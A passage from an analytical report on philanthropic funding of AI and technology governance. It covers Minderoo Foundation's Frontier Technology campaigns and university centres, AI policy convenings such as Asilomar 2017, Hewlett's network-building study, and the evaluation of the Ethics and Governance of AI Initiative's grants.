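While the universities did research, Frontier Technology's own staff worked on campaigns. Its head of policy, Burcu Kilic, came from the American campaign group Public Citizen, according to the OECD's page *Burcu Kilic*.

One campaign concerned "concealment clauses", which stop employees from talking about harassment or discrimination at work. Minderoo joined a coalition with Open MIC, an American group that organises shareholder campaigns, and two other organisations. According to Floberg's *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses*, the coalition compared companies' practices, chose which companies to approach, and then worked with shareholders to file proposals asking for reports on the risks of such clauses. When Amazon and Apple asked the US financial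 regulator for permission to leave the proposals off the ballot, the coalition successfully defended them.

Six proposals went to a vote in the 2021–22 season. Floberg, who works for Open MIC, reports majorities of 50 percent at Apple, 65 percent at IBM and 69 percent at Twitter. S&P Global (2022) gave the Twitter result as 51.1 percent. The two may have counted the votes differently, but the proposal passed on either count. At Meta, Facebook's owner, Floberg reports support from 62 percent of independent shareholders. Overall support was 18.97 percent, according to PRI's *Risks Associated with Use of Concealment Clauses at FACEBOOK, INC*, a record kept by an international network of investors. The gap is so large because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. PRI's *Report on Concealment Clauses* puts support at Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 12 percent.

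The companies' commitments are better evidence of success than the votes. Salesforce extended the protections of a Californian law against such clauses to all its American employees, and the coalition withdrew its proposal in return. Microsoft, Twilio and Expensify promised to stop using the clauses. However, Minderoo was one of several partners, and the Californian law was already pushing firms in this direction, so Minderoo's share of the credit is impossible to measure.

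The foundation planned to move on to protecting whistleblowers. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) announced plans for a public education campaign on the subject, a fund to study the "metaverse", and a project on how companies should account for their use of AI. The programme lost its place in the foundation's strategy the following year.

Minderoo also campaigned for small Australian publishers. A 2021 law, the News Media Bargaining Code, was meant to make Google and Facebook pay for news. It lets the government "designate" a platform, which then faces arbitration if it does not reach a deal with publishers. By November 2021 the government had designated neither company, but the threat of designation had led both to sign deals with large publishers. That month Minderoo offered to bargain for 24 small ones, including the *Greek Herald* and the *Star Observer*. It registered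 with the competition regulator, which allows small businesses to negotiate as a group.

The two companies reacted differently, according to Minderoo Foundation (2023), a submission to the Australian Treasury written in May 2022. Google began negotiating soon after the first letter. Facebook referred the publishers to a grant fund whose applications closed the day after its email, and refused to bargain with them as a group. Google signed at the end of May.

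Publishers disagreed about what had led Google to negotiate. Nelson Yap of the *Australian Property Journal* credited Andrew Forrest's involvement and had little hope for small publishers outside the group (Turvill, 2022, *Support for Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code grows*). Lawrence Gibbons of the *Star Observer* said the publishers would have got nothing without the law. Both could be right, since the law gave Google a reason to make a deal and Minderoo gave the publishers staff who had time to negotiate.

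*Google changes deal with small Australian publishers* (Muscat, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Google gave notice that it would end the individual agreements and proposed that a third party run the scheme instead. The agreements were originally meant to last five years, to the end of 2027. Emma McDonald, who had led the negotiations, left Minderoo the year before Google gave notice.

The terms of the Google deal are secret, so a programme that fought secrecy clauses in employment contracts had itself accepted a non-disclosure agreement. Minderoo complained to the Treasury that the platforms forced publishers to sign such agreements, and refusing would probably have meant no deal. But the secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much the publishers gained.

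### What a campaigning funder means for scholars

Minderoo described its university network as part of the effort to hold technology companies to account. For scholars who already wanted to do that, the network offered money from outside the industry and colleagues who could turn findings into shareholder proposals or submissions to government.

It also limited which questions fitted. Minderoo gave the network the themes of "tackling lawlessness, empowering workers, and reimagining technology". The first implies that technology companies operate outside the law. A legal scholar who suspected that existing law was mostly adequate but that regulators failed to enforce it could perhaps have worked under this theme, but would have been an unlikely choice. As with CSET, the funder openly preferred people who shared its view of the problem. Minderoo's research chair, Fiona David, said the foundation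 had wanted to support experts and activists who had been "unflinching" in their analysis of the industry.

There is less evidence of pressure after the grants. In 2021–22 the Cambridge centre's nine-member advisory board included Sarah Wynn-Williams, the chief executive of Frontier Technology, and Powles. McDonald also joined the board, according to Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Emma McDonald*. Advisers do not control a centre, and most of the others were academics or journalists with no obvious reason to protect Minderoo. Still, a Cambridge researcher who wanted to criticise the news bargaining law would have known that the person running Minderoo's campaign on it advised the centre. That might have made no difference, and none of the published material shows Minderoo changing anyone's findings.

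The centre's finances are harder to check. Its 2021–22 report has a table with rows for Minderoo's contribution and for other income, but the figures are blank.

Andrew Forrest's legal disputes make the matter more awkward. Advertisements on Facebook had used his image to promote fraudulent investments. In 2019, the year Minderoo set up Frontier Technology, his lawyers put Facebook on notice, which created a duty to preserve evidence. He brought a criminal case against Meta in Australia in 2022, but federal prosecutors dropped it in 2024. He also sued in California, where a judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*.

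That case was still under way in August 2026, when the judge punished Meta for losing evidence. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), the jury will have to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped create the scam advertisement. The ruling suggests that Forrest's complaint is serious. As the foundation's chairman, he had a personal claim against a company that the foundation's staff and scholars were trying to bring under stricter rules. The Sydney project on private law remedies dealt with a subject close to his lawsuit.

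This does not show that Forrest used the programme to help his case. He may have started both the programme and the case because he believed that Facebook was doing harm. The disputes also do not explain Facebook's refusal to bargain with the small publishers, because larger outlets such as the broadcaster SBS had no deal with it either. But "no vested interests" was the wrong description. If the centres had mentioned the litigation alongside their funding, readers could have judged how important it was.

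### The change of course

Minderoo's chief executive, Andrew Hagger, left in October 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Minderoo Foundation*. His successor, John Hartman, also ran Tattarang, the Forrests' private investment company. Business News' *Minderoo maps a path with 2030 vision* reports that in June 2023, after evaluating its 11 existing initiatives, the foundation set out a new strategy for 2030 that concentrated on communities, gender equality and natural ecosystems. Technology was not one of the three areas, and Cropp reports that Minderoo removed information about Frontier Technology from its website during 2023.

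The job cuts came later, in April 2024, when the foundation cut or changed about 100 posts, roughly a third of the total. Hartman wanted more of the money to reach outside organisations. Business News reported that the share going to beneficiaries had been 50 to 60 percent and that the target was now 70 to 80 percent. In the year to June 2023 Minderoo had spent A$31 million on staff for its projects and A$18 million on corporate salaries, together more than a fifth of its total spending of A$224.9 million.

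An in-house programme spends most of its money on salaries, so this reasoning put any team like Frontier Technology at risk. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the foundation had already dropped technology from its strategy before the cuts. A shortage of money is an even less likely cause, since the Forrests gave the foundation A$5 billion in shares in 2023, according to Grogan's *Barrister and businessman Allan Myers to replace Forrests as chair of Minderoo*.

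The evaluation may have found that the programme worked badly, but the published accounts include no results for technology. The new chief executive may have wanted a simpler organisation, or the founders may have had other priorities. Andrew and Nicola Forrest announced their separation in July 2023, which could have affected the foundation in ways outsiders can't see.

Minderoo continued to work on AI. In 2023 it became the main funder of a University of Technology Sydney programme that helps company directors govern AI. Official emails released by the eSafety Commissioner (2025) show that it held an AI summit at Minderoo Station, Andrew Forrest's remote property, in August 2024, a few months after the cuts. AI then became one of the foundation's "impact missions", a category for urgent problems outside its three main areas. Minderoo Foundation's *Impact Missions* describes these as issues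 "deeply valued by our Founders", which suggests that the foundation kept working on AI partly because a founder cared about it. The Forrests had given up the chair in October 2024 but stayed on the board.

By late 2025 Minderoo was again doing policy work under its own name. It set up SafeAI, which brings together experts, officials and civil society groups, and commissioned polls on AI regulation. On 14 May 2026 it held a roundtable at Parliament House in Canberra. The deputy prime minister and two other members of the government attended, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026). The foundation said the prime minister's later speech on AI reflected many of the roundtable's themes, including building public trust and coordinating policy across government. The prime minister could easily have arrived at these two themes without Minderoo.

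The new work is milder in tone. In 2022 Frontier Technology's mission was to "dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society". SafeAI's aim is "balanced policy" that protects people and allows responsible innovation. Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a timeline of the foundation's work from 2019 that includes the university network but omits the shareholder proposals. A reader of this page alone would think that Minderoo's AI policy had changed little.

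### What became of the centres

The outcome is clearest at Cambridge. On 20 July 2026 the centre joined the university's Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works mainly with businesses. Minderoo gave a new £3 million over three years to support its research, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026). Neff stayed on as executive director.

The move gives her team access to the institute's business network and may also change the centre's character. In its early years the centre presented itself as part of a network that would "re-balance power". One of its stated jobs is now to help companies through the transition to AI. It is too early to call this a retreat, because the gift is still meant to support research that informs policy and strengthens democratic institutions. The centre has continued after Frontier Technology ended, but the money still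 comes from Minderoo, so it has not shown that it could survive without the foundation.

Less public information is available about the other four centres. The network's five-year term ended in about 2025, and the foundation's timeline lists no further grants to Western Australia, UCLA, New York or Oxford. These centres may have continued with other money or under other names, but the lack of further grants suggests that the foundation gave up the idea of a single international network and kept its relationship with one university.

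Some staff stayed in the field. Alice Dawkins, who had helped set up Frontier Technology, became executive director of Reset.Tech Australia, a technology policy group, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alice Dawkins*. McDonald went to Seven West Media as a lawyer. Some of a programme's field building can outlast it, because staff take their knowledge and contacts to their next jobs.

### Comparison with other funders

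The Minderoo case shows that a foundation can drop a technology programme while its own wealth grows, and that a university centre can outlast the team that funded it, but it does not show how often either happens. Minderoo was also unusual in having a living founder with a lawsuit, a new chief executive, and a team that both gave grants and campaigned. We cannot tell from this case alone which of these mattered most.

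Other funders kept these roles further apart. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grants to CSET, but CSET wrote the policy advice under Georgetown's name. Omidyar Network can leave any lobbying to its company. Minderoo is Australian, so it did not need to separate its campaigns from its grants to avoid the American tax on lobbying.

The Public Interest Technology University Network gave universities much smaller grants than Minderoo did. In November 2020 the think tank New America and the Ford and Hewlett foundations awarded 25 grants worth nearly $4 million, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020). The average grant was about $160,000, compared with about US$2.8 million for Minderoo's five centres. Losing a grant of that size would hardly force a university to close anything, but $160,000 is also far too little to start a research centre.

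## Conferences and closed meetings: what the event records show

Minderoo's technology programme began after two conferences on AI governance, and other funders also had a lot of confidence in meetings. Foundations use the word "convenings" for the conferences, workshops and private meetings they pay for.

Organisers hoped that convenings would introduce people who would not otherwise meet. The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, the two anchors of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, wanted to connect people who build AI systems with people who understand their legal and social effects, according to Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the fund for the Miami Foundation. Hewlett expected mixing separate groups of cybersecurity experts to lead to more trust and joint research. Organisers also hoped that specialists would start using the same words for the same problems, agree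 on a public statement, and get to know officials who might later ask for their advice.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The best-documented meeting took place at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, an open letter on research priorities followed the Puerto Rico conference. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) records 146 attendees at the main Asilomar conference, which lasted two and a half days and followed a workshop for researchers the institute funded.

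*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk and Tallinn also spoke on the panel about superintelligence. Tallinn had co-founded the institute and one of the participating centres (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, 2017). The institute spent at most 6 percent of its $2 million budget for 2017, or about $120,000, on conferences and workshops. That is roughly $800 per attendee, which seems low for a residential meeting, so sponsors or guests may have paid some bills directly.

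The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar conference produced 23 principles for AI research and policy. Before the meeting, staff collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a draft list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes proposed competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported.

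Such a high threshold favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. One principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed it but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon and to distract from problems such as job losses. Fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy supported it because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Both signatures count equally towards the 1,273 from AI researchers that the Future of Life Institute reported for 2017. The total number of signatories has since reached 5,720, according to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

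The institute claimed that the principles "had real teeth", by which it meant that they openly mention superintelligence and existential risk, but they had no means of enforcement. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare them with the recommendations of a 1975 meeting at the same site, where 140 scientists discussed the dangers of genetic engineering. A year later, those recommendations became guidelines for research funding from the US National Institutes of Health, whereas no comparable agency backed the AI principles.

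Blue and Hogan mainly object that the people who make and sell a technology should not set the terms of public debate about it at an invitation-only event. They point out that a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the 1975 organisers attended, judged the original model out of date, partly because commercial interests in genetics had grown large. This is a strong argument against reviving the model for AI, since the Asilomar panels of 2017 included people from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Baidu.

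Other parts of Blue and Hogan's account are weaker. They say much of the programme was about the permissibility of innovation, ways around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. But the session on law covered how legal systems and treaties could keep pace with AI, and its speakers included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at "over 1000", about seven times the organiser's figure. They may have confused attendees with signatories.

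A resolution introduced in the California legislature in 2023 recites all 23 principles, according to the text on LegiScan, a service that tracks American bills. A resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and does not regulate anyone. The organiser also cited the principles in its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the same site to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), the conference secretariat itself adopted the resulting principles, based on the discussions. This required less agreement than a 90 percent vote would have.

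The guest list for the 2017 Asilomar conference may be more informative than the principles. Jason Matheny, then at IARPA, spoke on the policy panel. Helen Toner attended, as did Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Two years later Open Philanthropy funded CSET, which Matheny and Toner helped to start. The three may already have known each other, so the list is not evidence that the grant began at Asilomar. But it fits what the philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that for him the highlights of the conference were mainly the people.

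### Events with money from the pooled fund

Etulain and colleagues give figures for several events that the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund helped pay for. The table lists these figures alongside those for Asilomar.

| Event | Organiser | Funder | Reported attendance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial AI, Asilomar, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others | 146 | 23 principles |
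| AI Now symposium, 2017 | AI Now | Pooled fund | 103 at the expert workshop, 299 at the public event | Public talks, also streamed online |
| Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion, Rio de Janeiro, 2017 | Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, and Berkman Klein Center | Pooled fund | Over 170, from more than 40 countries | Three days of discussion and an online collection of resources |
| AGTech Forum, from 2017 | Berkman Klein Center | Pooled fund | Staff from 36 offices over four meetings | Training for state attorneys general and their staff |
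| Fairness conference, from 2018 | Academics, through a grant to Cornell University | Pooled fund, $166,714 | Not reported | Research papers every year |
| Toronto Declaration, May 2018 | Amnesty International and Access Now | Pooled fund, through a grant to Access Now | About two dozen at the drafting session | A declaration on discrimination |

The AI Now symposium had a waiting list of 390 people, 2,310 online viewers, and three "viewing parties" at Google offices in the US and Britain. These figures show that the symposium was popular, but not whether attendees learned anything or behaved differently afterwards.

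Attendance figures are also hard to compare. The available figure for a 2019 event on Chinese AI policy is 186 registrations, and some of those who registered probably did not attend. Online viewers may leave after five minutes. Estimating the effect of attending would require comparing attendees with similar people who did not attend, and Etulain and colleagues had no such comparison.

The case for a lasting effect is strongest for the fairness conference. It began as a small annual workshop, held alongside the main machine learning conferences, for people studying whether automated decisions are fair and open to challenge. The organisers used the grant to turn it into a separate conference, now called ACM FAccT, under the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. One of them, Solon Barocas, told the evaluators that he knew of many people who had met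 there and written a paper together for the following year, often across disciplines. An organiser is likely to remember the successes, but the papers are public, so a researcher could test his claim by checking how many pairs of authors had never worked together before.

The organisers had also planned to keep an up-to-date bibliography of the field, but gave up within the first year because too much new work was coming out. This suggests interest was growing quickly for reasons that went well beyond one grant.

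The AGTech Forum offered the most direct access to officials. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection and privacy law, and the forum taught them and their staff about privacy, cybersecurity and AI. Such training is probably not lobbying under American tax law, so a foundation can fund it without difficulty. The forum reached 36 offices, which is impressive coverage in a country with 50 states. The evaluation does not mention any investigation, settlement or change of practice that an office attributed to the forum, but the offices may not have been asked about this.

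### Two routes from meeting to policy

The Toronto Declaration deals with discrimination by machine learning systems. Its *Authors* page credits the original text to five policy specialists at Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group. A committee of activists and academics commented on the text, and the process ended in a full-day meeting, as Access Now (2018) reports. A Carnegie Mellon University group that took part says about two dozen technologists and human rights practitioners finalised and adopted the document in Toronto in May 2018.

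Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration on 16 May 2018, at the opening of the RightsCon conference. Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) names Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation as endorsers at the launch and also invites companies and governments to sign.

Evidence of the declaration's influence after the launch consists mostly of its drafters' own claims. Access Now became the only digital rights group on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, one of the five drafters, told Etulain and colleagues that promoting the declaration and using it to persuade people was one of the keys to the organisation's success. She may be right, but Access Now had already testified to the European Parliament on privacy law and taken part in a Commission review in 2017, which could equally explain its seat. The evaluation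 does not cite a passage in any law or official guideline that drew on the declaration, which would be better evidence of influence.

In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. What led to the principles is much less clear. Etulain and colleagues write that guidance from the Berkman Klein Center to an OECD expert group "resulted in" them. Their footnote cites the center's own interim report of January 2019, four months before the adoption. That report can support the claim that the center advised the group, but not the claim that its advice resulted in the principles. In the same passage, the evaluators more accurately describe grantees as linking their work to such changes only "tentatively".

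The center plausibly contributed something, because it ran a project comparing existing sets of AI principles and so had relevant knowledge. But other experts presumably advised the OECD too. Determining whether the center contributed would require knowing what it recommended and comparing the drafts from before and after its advice. The evaluation doesn't include either the advice or the drafts.

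### Hewlett's study of network building

Some of the sharpest criticism of convenings comes from a study that a funder, the Hewlett Foundation, commissioned from the consulting firm Camber Collective. The study examined how the foundation's cyber programme was building a network of experts who could inform policy. Camber finished *Evaluation of Network Building* in November 2016, and it became public in 2018.

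Camber's staff read grant documents and spent more than 40 hours interviewing over 30 people, about half of whom had Hewlett grants. Thirteen of the interviewees were academics, the largest group, and six had worked in government policymaking. The staff also built a database of the people and organisations in the field and the connections between them, which they displayed as an online map. They studied three cases of cyber policymaking and ten attempts to build a field or network in other areas, such as climate change and the conservative legal movement.

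The mapping and case studies confirmed that networks of experts already existed, but many of these networks were not connected to each other, and much of the experts' knowledge never reached officials. Several interviewees wanted a fuller map that showed each person's expertise. One said that experts knew each other superficially but knew little about each other's current work. A minority thought a map was pointless because the leading people already knew who the others were.

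Nearly all the interviewees criticised large one-off events as talking shops. One influential expert skipped the sessions but always went to the dinners. The meetings that interviewees praised usually had no more than 30 people, who came from different professions and met repeatedly, often in private. Most of these groups also set out to write practical policy proposals.

Camber's main example was the Berklett Group at Harvard, which brought together academics, campaigners, company staff, journalists and people from the intelligence services for sessions of seven or eight hours. Its report "Don't Panic" won press coverage and led to testimony in Congress, but it made little impression on conservatives, and several prominent interviewees had never heard of it. Camber gives the cost as $380,000 in one place and about $500,000 in another.

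Useful meetings can be much cheaper. One academic brought an official from the Federal Communications Commission to a university. She heard researchers discuss ten topics relevant to her work and told them what her team was struggling with. Camber estimated that the visit cost $5,000 and credited it with new contacts and more relevant research.

Former officials said personal contact mattered so much because they had almost no time to read, and when they needed advice they telephoned someone they already trusted. An expert who has met an official over dinner therefore has an advantage over one who has written a better paper.

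The study has serious limits. Nearly half of the grants were less than a year old, and half had no written report yet. Hewlett's programme officer helped draw up an early list of interviewees, and Camber published no names, so nobody can check how balanced the group was or repeat the interviews. A map from one point in time can't show whether the network grew, let alone whether Hewlett made it grow. Its subject was cybersecurity, where classified information shuts out more people than in most debates on AI. Grantees have little to gain by criticising their funder's methods, however, which makes their complaints about convenings more believable.

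Camber's interviewees complained that a small circle of famous experts dominated policy debates and that the network leaned politically left. Small private meetings build trust among the people who attend, but they could easily make such a circle harder to enter. Camber recommended choosing the guests more carefully and including more conservatives, which leaves the choice with the organiser and the funder.

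### Invitations, travel and private meetings

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only". The seven-member scientific committee for the 2017 meeting included people from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and most of the speakers worked in the US or Britain. The Rio symposium drew people from a much wider range of countries, but only six of the fund's 39 grantees were based outside the US.

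Travel costs also affect who comes. One of Camber's interviewees said there were so many cyber events that only well-funded organisations could attend them all, which left companies and government agencies to dominate the discussion. A funder can correct this by paying for flights and hotels. Neither the Future of Life Institute's annual report nor the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues gives a figure for travel, so it is unclear whether the fund paid for the guests in Rio to attend or they needed employers who could afford to send them.

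Privacy has a reasonable purpose. A former official now in industry told Camber that he and his corporate colleagues could never say what they really thought, because they always had to represent their company. The Asilomar organisers had a light confidentiality rule, which they called the "FrieNDA", under which they published a talk only if the speaker agreed. They expected to post almost everything, and put many of the talks and panels online. The conference page has no record of the small-group discussions, where much of the work on the principles took place.

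Other meetings left far fewer records. New America used money from the fund to hold closed-door events on AI policy, but the evaluation does not give their dates or guests. The We Robot conference received $20,000 on terms that required no report. Seven of Camber's interviewees independently praised the Cyber Loop, a members-only online forum whose participants had included White House officials, but its members do not disclose the full list of participants to outsiders.

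In 2018, before Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress, people from the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab had dinner with him and gave him their views on AI and content moderation. Few researchers get that kind of access to the head of a large technology company. The evaluation's source for the dinner is a report by the Media Lab, whose own people attended, and it does not include what anyone said.

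## A commissioned evaluation: the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017 to 2022

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a pooled fund that helped pay for several of these meetings, spent most of its money at Harvard and MIT. It later became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Because its evaluation was published, outsiders can learn much more about this programme than about most others from the period.

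### Donors and decision-makers

Omidyar Network (2017) announced the fund on 10 January 2017, with $27 million from five donors. Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, promised $10 million each, so almost three-quarters of the money came from two technology fortunes. Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each. The founders wanted people other than engineers and corporations to shape AI. Hoffman himself had chaired LinkedIn until Microsoft finished buying it in December 2016, as GeekWire pointed out.

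The evaluators, Etulain and colleagues, count only $26 million. They leave out Pallotta without saying whether his money arrived, and they credit the Omidyar share to Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded. The grants came to $23,325,884, which is $2.7 million less than the evaluators' total and $3.7 million less than the announced one. Some of the difference presumably went to the director's pay, administration and the evaluation itself.

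The Miami Foundation was the fiscal sponsor. In their joint proposal, the two anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, promised research, prototypes, teaching and a direct effect on policy and technology. They also promised a "common roof" under which academics, campaigners and companies would meet.

At the launch, the plan was for the three largest donors and the two anchors to form a governing board and distribute the awards. In October 2017 a steering committee began advising on the choice of grantees. It had 18 members, but only six could vote. The committee hired Tim Hwang as director to oversee the grants and coordinate project selection with the two anchors. Etulain and colleagues do not name the six voting members, so readers cannot tell whether the anchors had votes.

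The biggest decision, to give the two anchors most of the first round of grants, came before the committee existed. The anchors received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million awarded, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million. The center's grant agreement for that year is dated 18 September 2017, a few weeks before the committee began work.

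### Three routes to a grant

The Initiative gave out money in three ways.

| Route | Awards | Amount | Share of money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62.1% | $2.9 million |
| Grants found through personal networks | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% | $279,000 |
| Open call, 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% | $107,000 |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

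The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two. The Media Lab's last annual grant was for 2018, the year before its director, Joichi Ito, resigned. Five other parts of Harvard received another $1.3 million. In total, Harvard and MIT received 68 percent of all the money.

Hwang and the anchors found the 29 network grantees among people they already knew. The evaluators call this a "Silicon Valley mindset", meaning quick decisions without much formal process. There was a reasonable case for it in 2017, because the field was small, the anchors knew a good part of it, and a formal competition might have taken most of a year. Some of the network grants also look well chosen in hindsight, including those to the Oxford Internet Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts.

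But it made the two largest recipients gatekeepers for almost everyone else. About a fifth of the network money, $1.6 million, went to other parts of Harvard or to projects that the anchors had helped to start. These may all have been good projects, and the Shorenstein Center at Harvard, for instance, had Joan Donovan, a leading specialist on media manipulation. Still, people tend to know the merits of their neighbours' work better than those of strangers' work, and an outside panel might have compared the two more carefully.

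The arrangement also gave other groups a reason to stay on good terms with Harvard and MIT. There is no evidence that anyone softened a criticism of either university in the hope of a grant, but such evidence would be very hard to find. The selection effect is easier to see, because 97 percent of the money was not open to applications.

The evaluators should have explained more about the grant for COGSEC, a conference on disinformation. Their list of grants has a joint entry naming the University of Texas at Austin and Hwang himself as recipients of "$400,000 each". If each received that much, the listed grants would exceed the reported total by about $340,000. If they shared $400,000, the list would fall about $60,000 short, which a grant to the University of Utah could explain, because Utah appears in the list of products but not in the list of grants. A shared $400,000 therefore seems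 more likely. The evaluators call Hwang the Initiative's "previous director" but do not say when he left or who approved the grant.

The open call, on AI and the news, invited small and experimental projects. Seven grants on the evaluators' list that deal with journalism or public documents total exactly $750,000, so their recipients are almost certainly the winners. They are the *Seattle Times*, the City University of New York, the Rochester Institute of Technology, the fact-checking groups Chequeado in Argentina and Tattle in India, and two makers of document software, MuckRock and Legal Robot. None of the seven belonged to Harvard or MIT. The call reached people whom the anchors' networks had apparently missed, although a call about news would have attracted newsrooms in any case, and seven winners are too few to prove much.

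### Which institutions and countries gained

Academic institutions made up 46 percent of the grantees and received 80 percent of the money. Think tanks and other research organisations received 5 percent, advocacy groups 5 percent, media organisations 4 percent and technology companies 2 percent. Most of this imbalance came from the founding decision to have two academic anchors. Excluding the anchors, academic institutions received a little under half of the remaining money.

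Six grantees, 15 percent of the total, were outside the US, with two each in South America, Britain and Asia. This count seems slightly low because it leaves out the University of Regina, which is in Canada, and probably also the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, whose grant went through an American charity. Even with both included, the eight institutions received only $1.7 million, or 7 percent of the money, and the four in South America and Asia received $555,000, or 2.4 percent. These figures somewhat understate the Initiative's international work, because the anchors spent some of their own money abroad.

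### How the evaluators worked

In August 2021 the Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, to assess what the Initiative had achieved and how long the results might last. (Caribou's *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* describes the foundation as one of the funders, although it does not appear among the donors.)

The evaluators read more than 200 documents, including proposals, grant agreements, financial papers and grantees' reports. They requested 37 interviews and held 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the anchors and two with outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, but only eight replied.

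The Initiative had never written down a theory of change, an account of how its activities were meant to produce the results it wanted. So the evaluators put one together from the founding documents. They then looked for four kinds of results: useful research and products, better-informed officials and companies, changes in policy or practice, and a stronger research community.

### What the grantees reported

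Fourteen grantees, just over a third, gave examples of informing officials or companies. Ten, or 26 percent, linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven, or 18 percent, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes. Those seven had received $1.4 million, about 6 percent of the money.

These percentages count every grantee equally, so a conference that received $20,000 counts as much as the Berkman Klein Center. The report's examples come from ten grantees, the two anchors and eight smaller ones. The eight smaller grantees received $2.8 million in total, about a fifth of what the anchors received, but they account for most of the clearest examples.

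The figures make it harder to argue that the anchors needed 62 percent of the money to achieve policy results, but they don't show that the anchors wasted it. The anchors also taught courses, ran fellowships and advised governments, work that rarely produces traceable results. A small grant to an established campaign group can also make that group look unusually efficient, because other donors paid for most of the campaign.

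The grantees produced more than 250 publications. To see how much other scholars used them, the evaluators took a random sample of 45 academic pieces, whose citation counts ranged from 0 to 985. About a third had at least 100 citations, and nearly a third had five or fewer. The share with at least 100 is impressive for papers that were at most about five years old, though interest in AI ethics was growing fast, and similar papers without the grants might have done about as well. The evaluators did not compare the sample with any such papers.

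The list of publications also includes an article that the Initiative cannot have paid for. The law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain published it in *The Atlantic* in October 2016, three months before the fund opened. It argued that companies holding personal data should owe their users a duty of loyalty, much as doctors do to their patients. The evaluators credit work on the same idea at the Berkman Klein Center, which Zittrain co-founded, with supporting the Data Care Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2018 and again in 2021. The idea predates the grants, though they may have helped the center promote it.

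Grantees also built or improved 21 software products. MuckRock told the evaluators that 4,000 newsrooms used its platform, but the evaluators had little information about the use of most of the other products and could not always tell which were still running.

### The clearest results

The ACLU of Massachusetts received $500,000 and used it for "Press Pause on Face Surveillance", a campaign to stop governments from using face surveillance software. Police can use this software to identify people on camera without their knowledge. The grant paid for a new policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, who helped the organisation run a public education campaign across the state and fight for local bans.

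Etulain and colleagues say the campaign contributed to eight bans in Massachusetts cities and towns, although the group itself mentioned seven in its survey answer. The state legislature also ordered a study of tighter rules. In October 2021 Boston's city council voted unanimously for an ordinance that put AI surveillance technology under its oversight.

This is probably the most convincing case in the evaluation because each step is specific. The money paid for a person who gave the organisation skills it had lacked, and the bans followed. But the evidence for the organisation's role comes from its own survey answer. Cities elsewhere in America were also banning the technology, so some of these towns might have acted anyway. Interviews with a few town councillors would have helped to establish how much the campaign mattered.

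The Amazon case is better confirmed. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote a paper on why software alone cannot settle questions of fairness under European discrimination law. Amazon then built the paper's bias test into a product for its cloud customers and publicly credited the researchers, so the evidence of influence does not depend on the grantee's word. Amazon may have acted partly for good publicity, but it had no need to credit this particular paper.

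Other results are plausible but harder to attribute:

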